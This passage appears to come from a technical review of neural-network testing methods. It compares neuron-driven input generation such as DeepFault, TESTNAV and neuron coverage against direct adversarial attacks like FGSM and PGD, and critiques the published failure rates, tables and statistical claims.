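DeepFault's results on CIFAR-10 are an example. The failure rates are for ten target neurons, but the L1 distances are averages over all networks and numbers of targets, so the two match only approximately.

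| Neurons chosen by | L1 | Failures, CIFAR_1 | Failures, CIFAR_2 | Failures, CIFAR_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | 6,576 | 80% | 53% | 38% |
| Random choice | 4,988 | 21% | 16% | 9% |
| Ochiai | 4,825 | 84% | 53% | 12% |
| D* | 4,823 | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Ochiai found more failures than random choice on all three networks, with slightly smaller changes to the inputs. This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters on the first two networks, since larger changes can't explain the difference. The contrast was just as strong on MNIST_3, where the cap kept the distances nearly equal. With ten targets, each of the three formulas gave a failure rate of 87%, compared with 13% for random neurons.

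Ochiai also dominates Tarantula on CIFAR_1 and CIFAR_2. On CIFAR_3 neither dominates the other. Tarantula caused three times as many failures there, but over all the CIFAR-10 experiments its largest change to any colour value averaged 19.4 grey levels, against 7.8 for Ochiai. Eniser and colleagues call Tarantula the best formula for CIFAR-10 by a wide margin, without accounting for its larger changes.

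D* stays on the front only because its L1 is two units below Ochiai's. D* found no failures on CIFAR_2. An unchanged image is always on the front, or tied with a result that is, because nothing can be closer to the seed. The front excludes results that are worse in every respect, but the tester still has to decide which of the rest are useful.

### TESTNAV

*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) searches for such a front directly. It uses ordinary distortions rather than driving neurons, and looks for combinations that lower a network's performance while leaving the inputs recognisable. It applies each combination to a whole test set.

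A setting consists of four whole numbers from 0 to 5, one for the strength of each distortion. For images, the distortions are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, so (0, 5, 0, 0) means strong glass blur and no other distortion. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 settings. Each receives one score for the drop in the network's performance and another for the similarity of the distorted inputs to the originals.

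The search uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm for problems with two or more goals:

1. Draw 110 settings at random and compute both scores for each.
2. Combine pairs of settings and change some of the numbers at random to make new ones, rounding to whole strengths.
3. Score any setting that is new.
4. Put the settings that nothing dominates in the first group. Set them aside, put the settings that nothing else dominates in the second group, and so on.
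5. Keep the best 110, taking whole groups in order. If a group doesn't fit, keep the settings whose scores differ most from their neighbours'.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 5 keeps the search from collecting many nearly identical trade-offs between the two scores. A weighted sum of the scores doesn't prevent this and tends to pull the search towards one part of the Pareto front.

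Arif and colleagues tested an image classifier on 10,000 photographs, a language model that detects paraphrases, and a code-writing model on two sets of programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). They scored all 1,296 settings in each case, so they knew the true fronts, which contained 12 to 30 settings. The table shows how early each search found the settings on the front. A value near 1 means almost immediately, and random order gives about 0.5. Greedy search and the genetic algorithm both maximise the lower of the two scores.

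| Task and similarity measure | TESTNAV | Greedy search | Genetic algorithm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, SSIM | 0.704 | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Images, KID | 0.686 | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrases, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.693 | 0.526 |
| Paraphrases, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| HumanEval, chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.502 |
| HumanEval, BERT-F1 | 0.730 | 0.783 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
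| MBPP, chrF | 0.697 | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| MBPP, BERT-F1 | 0.690 | 0.751 | 0.631 | 0.490 |

(KID compares sets of images, much as FID does. For text, chrF compares strings of characters, and BERT-F1 compares a language model's representations of the words.)

TESTNAV comes first in three of the eight rows. It is clearly better on images, but for text and code, greedy search or the genetic algorithm usually finds the front sooner. Arif and colleagues suggest that their method helps most when the front is broad. At best, it found the complete front 2.15 times as fast as a rival that also found all of it. TESTNAV had to score between 35.8% and 89.3% of all settings to find the complete front, and with only 1,296 settings, the saving over trying them all can be small.

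The tuning also favoured TESTNAV. Arif and colleagues tested 64 combinations of search parameters for TESTNAV and chose the one that best recovered the true fronts on the same four benchmarks. They then ran the genetic algorithm with those values.

The most surprising result came from removing one of the two goals. Searching only for performance drops scored between 0.185 and 0.384, worse than random order, presumably because it favored inputs too damaged to be on the front. Searching only for similarity scored between 0.612 and 0.771, never more than 0.085 away from TESTNAV. It must have beaten TESTNAV at least once, since TESTNAV's best score was 0.730. Most of the useful compromises are probably among the mild distortions, and a search that starts there finds them without checking for errors. The same may not hold for driven neurons, where most small perturbations cause no failure.

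The choice of similarity measure also affects which settings best balance closeness against failures found. For images, the Pareto front has 27 settings with either SSIM or KID, but 21 of the SSIM settings use only one or two distortions, while 16 of the KID settings use three or four.

One experiment used measures of neuron activity to guide the search on images. The best was a finer version of neuron coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. It eventually found 90.0% of the SSIM front and 99.3% of the KID front, against 99.3% of each for TESTNAV. These results are modest, because there were only 1,296 settings and the budget of 6,480 proposals was enough to try each one five times. Trying every setting once in random order would have found both fronts in full. Another measure, which tracks the most active neurons in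 each layer, found only 49.6% of the SSIM front. High neuron activity was therefore an unreliable guide to settings that cause errors on recognisable images.

### What a fair comparison must report

A fair comparison of two neuron-driven methods needs the same trained network and the same seeds. For each method, it should report:

- **The failure rate at several distances**, by at least two measures. L∞ alone would hide the faint but widespread changes that DeepFault makes.
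- **The number of fault types** at each distance, from the same number of generated images.
- **The cost in runs of the network.** Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass, which puts one-step and many-step methods on the same scale. DeepFault with ten targets needs about a dozen passes per image, while 30 steps of multi-stage ascent need at least 60.
- **The stopping rule**, since a method that checks the answer after every round has more chances to find an error.
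- **The result for random neurons** at the same distances, which separates the effect of choosing neurons from the effect of moving the image.

If one of the methods comes from an earlier paper, the new results should also reproduce that paper's figures or explain why they differ.

People should label a sample of the images at every distance, because false failures, in which people no longer see the original class, become more common as images move further from the original. Suppose that 60% of images fail when the distance is capped at 0.1, and people still see the original class in 98% of those failures. At a cap of 0.4, 95% fail, but people see the original class in only half of those. The genuine failure rate is then about 59% at the smaller cap and 48% at the larger one, so relaxing the cap would raise the reported failure rate but reduce the number of real errors found.

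## Comparison with attacks on the output

For small changes under a cap, a short calculation shows how much a neuron-driven method can lose by not targeting the answer directly.

### The most that a small change can do

Let m be the lead of the correct class's score over that of one wrong class, and let g be the gradient of m with respect to the input. A small change d alters the lead by about

g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

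Since no dᵢ can exceed the cap ε, the lead can fall by at most

ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁

A direct attack on that wrong class reaches this limit by moving every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the lead. A neuron-driven step can tie with it, but only by moving every pixel that matters in the same direction. If the two agree on pixels that carry a share p of ‖g‖₁, and both move each pixel by the full cap, the neuron-driven step lowers the lead by

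ε‖g‖₁(2p − 1)

Agreement on three quarters of the total gives half the effect, and agreement on half gives none.

In the two-pixel network, g is (3.5, −4), so ‖g‖₁ is 7.5. Driving h2 moves both pixels in the direction that lowers the lead, so the lead falls by 7.5ε, as it does in the direct attack. Driving both neurons moves pixel b in that direction but pixel a in the opposite one, so p is 4/7.5, or about 0.53, and the lead falls by only 0.5ε.

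The direct attack also drives hidden neurons. In a network where each layer feeds only the next, the chain rule gives, for the neurons n of any one hidden layer,

∇m = Σₙ (∂m/∂aₙ) · ∇aₙ

In the two-pixel network, the weights ∂m/∂aₙ are 1 for h1 and −1.5 for h2. The direct attack therefore lowers the lead by pushing h1 down and h2 up, in proportion to each neuron's effect on the answer. DeepFault replaces these weights with a list of neurons for each class, treats all the neurons on the list equally, and only pushes them upward.

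FGSM can fall short of the limit when there are more than two classes, because the gradient of the loss mixes the directions towards all the wrong classes. Suppose brightening two pixels makes class B gain on the correct class at rates of 3 and −1, and class C at rates of −1 and 3, and the network gives B and C equal probability. FGSM brightens both pixels, and each wrong class gains 2ε. Driving a neuron that supports only B could brighten the first pixel and darken the second, so that B gains 4ε. A tester can get the same 4ε by attacking each wrong class directly in turn, which takes one gradient per class.

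### When the slope misleads

The calculation assumes that the slope at the seed stays the same all the way to the cap. The slope may change if a neuron switches on along the way. A leaky ReLU neuron with a negative sum has only a hundredth of its usual slope, so it has little influence on a direct attack, even if switching it on would change the answer.

Suppose a made-up network has one input pixel, b, which is 0.5 at the seed and can change by at most 0.1. A hidden neuron outputs h = leakyReLU(10b − 5.5), and class A leads class B by 0.3 + (b − 0.5) − h.

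| Method | Pixel b | h | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.305 |
| FGSM | 0.4 | −0.015 | 0.215 |
| Driving h | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

FGSM darkens the pixel because that lowers the lead at first, and it misses the error. Driving h finds it.

PGD would probably find the error too, because it can start from random points. At any start above 0.55, h is switched on and the slope leads to the error. A quarter of the allowed starting points lie there, so 20 random restarts would find the error 99.7% of the time.

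Restarts help less on a full image. Driving the made-up neuron with 784 inputs can raise its sum by 3.9, but a random start under the same cap typically moves the sum by less than 0.1. If the neuron's sum is −2 at the seed, it will stay off at practically every random start. The 100,000 restarts by Mądry and colleagues also began at random points, so they could have missed regions where such neurons turn on. A tester could check this by also starting PGD from neuron-driven images and counting the seeds for which only those starts lead to a failure.

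In one practical example, the audit trigger in ContextBench, an internal target succeeded where the output gave too little guidance. However, finding that target required examples of the trigger.

### Chosen neurons against random ones

Eniser and colleagues did not compare DeepFault with a direct attack. They compared it with driving random neurons, using 100 images for each setting with chosen neurons and 500 for each setting with random ones. These are the failure rates on MNIST:

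| Network | Targets | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 74% | 84% | 80% | 41% |
| MNIST_1 | 10 | 77% | 80% | 77% | 25% |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 51% |
| MNIST_2 | 10 | 60% | 77% | 74% | 14% |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 84% | 90% | 87% | 61% |
| MNIST_3 | 10 | 87% | 87% | 87% | 13% |

Most of these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. Depth is unlikely to explain them either, because Eniser and colleagues distributed the random neurons across layers much like the suspicious ones. So on these networks, the scores identify neurons that are better to drive. But driving a single random neuron made 41 to 61% of the images fail, so a method can look strong here without choosing its neurons especially well.

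The results on CIFAR-10 are weaker. In a significance test, Tarantula and Ochiai differed from random choice on all six networks, but D* differed only on the three MNIST networks. A significant difference can also favor random choice. With fifty targets on CIFAR_3, the average loss was 0.04 for Ochiai and 0.48 for random neurons, so targeting random neurons pushed the network further from the correct answer.

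Without a direct attack for comparison, we cannot tell whether a failure rate of 84% is close to the maximum the cap allows.

### The re-run on thousands of images

Hashemifar and colleagues re-ran DeepFault with neurons chosen by Tarantula and by Ochiai, and in both cases the failure rates were much lower than in the original paper.

| Network | Targets | Original | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 74% | 62% |
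| MNIST_3 | 10 | 87% | 20% |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 to 50 | 76–86% | 51–58% |
| CIFAR_3 | 10 to 50 | about 27–40% | 4–14% |

The smaller changes to the MNIST images and the switch to ordinary ReLU probably account for some of the drop. The two versions may also have driven different neurons, since their activation thresholds may differ. On CIFAR-10, the step size may also have contributed. The re-run used the original value of 10, but its effect depends on whether the program stores pixels from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

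At least one calculation differs between the two papers. A misclassified image has a loss of at least 0.69, because the network gives the correct class a probability of no more than one half. If 62% of images are misclassified, the average loss must be at least 0.43, but the figure reported in the re-run is 0.053. Its program may have divided the loss by the number of images in a batch one extra time.

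The re-run also did not reproduce the original ranking of the formulas. With one target on MNIST_1, Ochiai beat Tarantula by 84% to 74% in the original paper but lost by 46% to 62% in the re-run. The re-run's third formula, Barinel, adds no independent check. When every image counts towards the hit spectrum, Barinel and Tarantula both depend only on the ratio of as to af, so they rank the neurons identically, and their accuracies match in all 18 settings.

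The re-run did not include random neurons, so the evidence that suspicious neurons work better than random ones still comes from the original experiments, which used 100 images per setting.

### Whether the failures depend on the targets

Even if direct attacks cause more errors, driving neurons could help a developer diagnose failures by showing which neurons were responsible. This works only if the failures depend on the target neurons.

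Hashemifar and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.90 to 1 between activating the suspicious neurons and failing. But the published figures indicate that they correlated the share of all altered images that activated these neurons with the share of failed images that did. If activation were unrelated to failure, the two shares would be equal and the correlation would be perfect.

The same figures allow a better comparison. With one Ochiai target on MNIST_2, 49.9% of the altered images activated the target, 68.5% of the failed images did, and 51.1% of all the images failed. The failure rate among images that activated the target was therefore

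0.685 × 0.511 / 0.499 = 70%

The same calculation for five of DeepFault's settings with Ochiai gives:

| Network | Targets | Failure rate, targets active | Failure rate, targets not active |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST_1 | 1 | 48% | 31% |
| MNIST_2 | 1 | 70% | 32% |
| MNIST_3 | 1 | 56% | 29% |
| CIFAR_1 | 10 | 53% | 47% |
| CIFAR_2 | 10 | 38% | 38% |

On MNIST, images that activated the target failed considerably more often. That supports the idea behind DeepFault, although the target may be easier to activate on images that were already close to an error. On CIFAR-10, activating the targets made little or no difference to how often images failed.

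The figures for Tarantula are harder to understand. With one target on MNIST_1, 62% of the altered images failed, but only 7% of those that failed activated the target by the paper's definition. An ordinary ReLU neuron that is off has zero gradient, so driving it should leave the image unchanged. The program may have taken the gradient before applying the ReLU, or it may have counted a neuron as activated only when its output was well above zero.

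After a direct attack, a tester can also diagnose the error by multiplying each neuron's change in activation by its effect on the lead. In the two-pixel network, the attack lowers h1 by 0.3 and raises h2 by 0.3. The change in h1 reduces A's lead by 0.3 and the change in h2 reduces it by 0.45, so h2 accounts for 60% of the drop. In larger networks, a neuron's effect changes as the input moves away from the original, so the tester would have to add up these products over many small steps. This method starts from the error itself, so the tester doesn't need a list of suspicious neurons.

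### Error rates against FGSM

Rashedi and Schupp compared their method with DeepFault and FGSM, but only on running time and memory. They gave error rates only for their own method, and those rates count only the images that the network assigned to class 0, so they leave out errors in favour of other classes. A version of FGSM aimed at class 0 would be the natural baseline, since it needs no hit spectrum.

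Driving the chosen neurons harder also stopped helping on some networks. For a fully connected network tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, the rate was exactly 63.69% whether the method used fifty targets, took ten steps or made each step five times as large. The images may have moved so far that further changes no longer affected the network's answers.

Their method needs less memory than FGSM on the larger networks, but this doesn't show that it finds better failures.

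### Adding neuron coverage to a direct attack

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, combined the two approaches by adding a neuron term to existing direct attacks. One was PGD. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed cap but penalises the size of the perturbation δ. With the new term, the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

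α · L + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ div(outₗ(x + δ), U)

Here L is a loss that is low when the network gives a wrong answer, α is its weight, and outₗ is the list of activations in layer l. The function div measures how far outₗ is from a uniform list U, and is zero when all neurons in the layer respond equally. Raising λ evens out the activations, which tends to activate inactive neurons and so increase neuron coverage.

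They ran the attacks on four networks for MNIST, two for CIFAR-10 and two that predict a steering angle from a photograph of the road. In total they generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. The average success rate of the attacks fell as λ rose:

| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

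The first-order argument predicts this, because a change that also has to even out activations can do less to alter the answer. The added term didn't always lower the success rate, though, since about 23% of the test sets that used it still reached 100%.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then measured how coverage correlated with three desirable properties of a test set: attack success, naturalness (measured by the inception score and FID), and how evenly the network's answers were spread over the classes. For each property they computed 64 correlations, over different networks, attacks and coverage thresholds, and counted a correlation of 0.7 or more as strong.

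| Property | Strong correlation in favour of coverage | Correlation against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude in their abstract that higher coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural images and more biased answers. Their correlations are less clear than this conclusion. The average correlations with attack success, taken over the networks, are between −0.08 and 0.10, except for one of −0.38 for the Carlini-Wagner attack at a threshold of zero. The average correlations with the spread of answers are all slightly positive, so higher coverage went with slightly less bias. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe their result more cautiously as a lack of correlation.

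The added term also didn't always change coverage by much. At a threshold of 0.2, it raised the coverage of one CIFAR-10 network by only 4.3% of its original value on average. At a threshold of 0.75, it lowered the coverage of a steering network by 16%. Correlations over such a narrow range of coverage are a weak test of whether coverage matters. The fall in success as λ rises is better evidence, because the experiment varied λ directly.

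The evidence on naturalness is more consistently against coverage. The average correlation between coverage and FID was positive for both attacks at every threshold, so images with higher coverage looked less like real ones. But FID is unreliable for sets of only 100 images, and more than half of the PGD results on naturalness were not statistically significant.

To study bias, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each MNIST digit and raised their coverage by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the altered images as 8. Ordinary images of 8s activate more neurons than those of most other digits, so one way to raise coverage is to make other digits look more like an 8. This plausibly explains the bias, but the experiment lacks a comparison with λ set to zero, and a direct attack might also have favoured 8. The reported evenness score of 0.26 can't be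 right. With 45% of the answers in one of ten classes, the score must be at least 0.30, even if all the other answers fall in a single second class.

They also object to coverage on conceptual grounds, because it checks whether each neuron has been active at some point and ignores combinations. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single photograph containing both gives full coverage of the two neurons but doesn't test the network on a stop sign without a vehicle.

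An earlier short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), argues that errors credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that looks for adversarial inputs. It reports such inputs throughout the small regions into which coverage measures divide a network's activity, so reaching a new region may do little to indicate whether an error is likely there. The argument fits DeepXplore and DLFuzz, whose objectives include class scores as well as neuron activations.

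Researchers still disagree about how to define coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) criticises a newer measure called Neural Coverage, which was meant to satisfy eight design requirements. The paper found that adding a test to a set can lower the set's coverage and that the order of the tests can change it, neither of which should happen. It also questions how the original study decided which test sets were better.

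### Whether these results apply to chosen neurons

In DeepFault's defence, raising coverage uses a different mechanism from driving chosen neurons. The coverage term pulls every neuron in a layer towards the average, so it can weaken a suspicious neuron that is already strongly active. DeepFault is designed to raise only a few neurons that were active on errors. Its results against random neurons on MNIST also show that the choice of neurons can matter a great deal.

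So the coverage experiments don't refute DeepFault. But outperforming randomly chosen neurons is much easier than outperforming a direct attack, and the first-order limit applies to any choice of neurons. There is also little evidence that the neurons add much when a search has another goal. In SUNTest, removing them from the fitness function reduced the gain from retraining by only 0.3 percentage points.

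Replacing the coverage term in Harel-Canada and colleagues' design with the activation of the chosen neurons could settle more of this. Setting λ to zero would give a pure direct attack, and a very large λ would give almost pure neuron driving. Repeating the experiment with randomly chosen neurons at the same values of λ would show what the choice of neurons contributes.

The results should list each failure as a pair, the seed and the wrong class it reached. Suppose driving neurons turns a 4 into a 9. If a direct attack aimed at class 9 does the same under the same cap, driving neurons has found nothing new for that seed. If several restarts of the direct attack fail, driving neurons has found an error that the attack missed. Counting wrong classes alone can't distinguish these cases, because an ordinary direct attack usually stops at the nearest wrong class and so reports fewer classes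 than it could reach.

Networks trained to resist attacks would be the best place to test whether driving neurons can succeed where a direct attack fails. On an ordinary network, a strong direct attack succeeds on almost every seed if the cap is large enough, leaving few seeds on which another method could do better. On the hardened MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD failed on most images, so driving neurons might succeed on many seeds that PGD missed. Eniser and colleagues, Hashemifar and colleagues, and Rashedi and Schupp all tested ordinarily trained networks.
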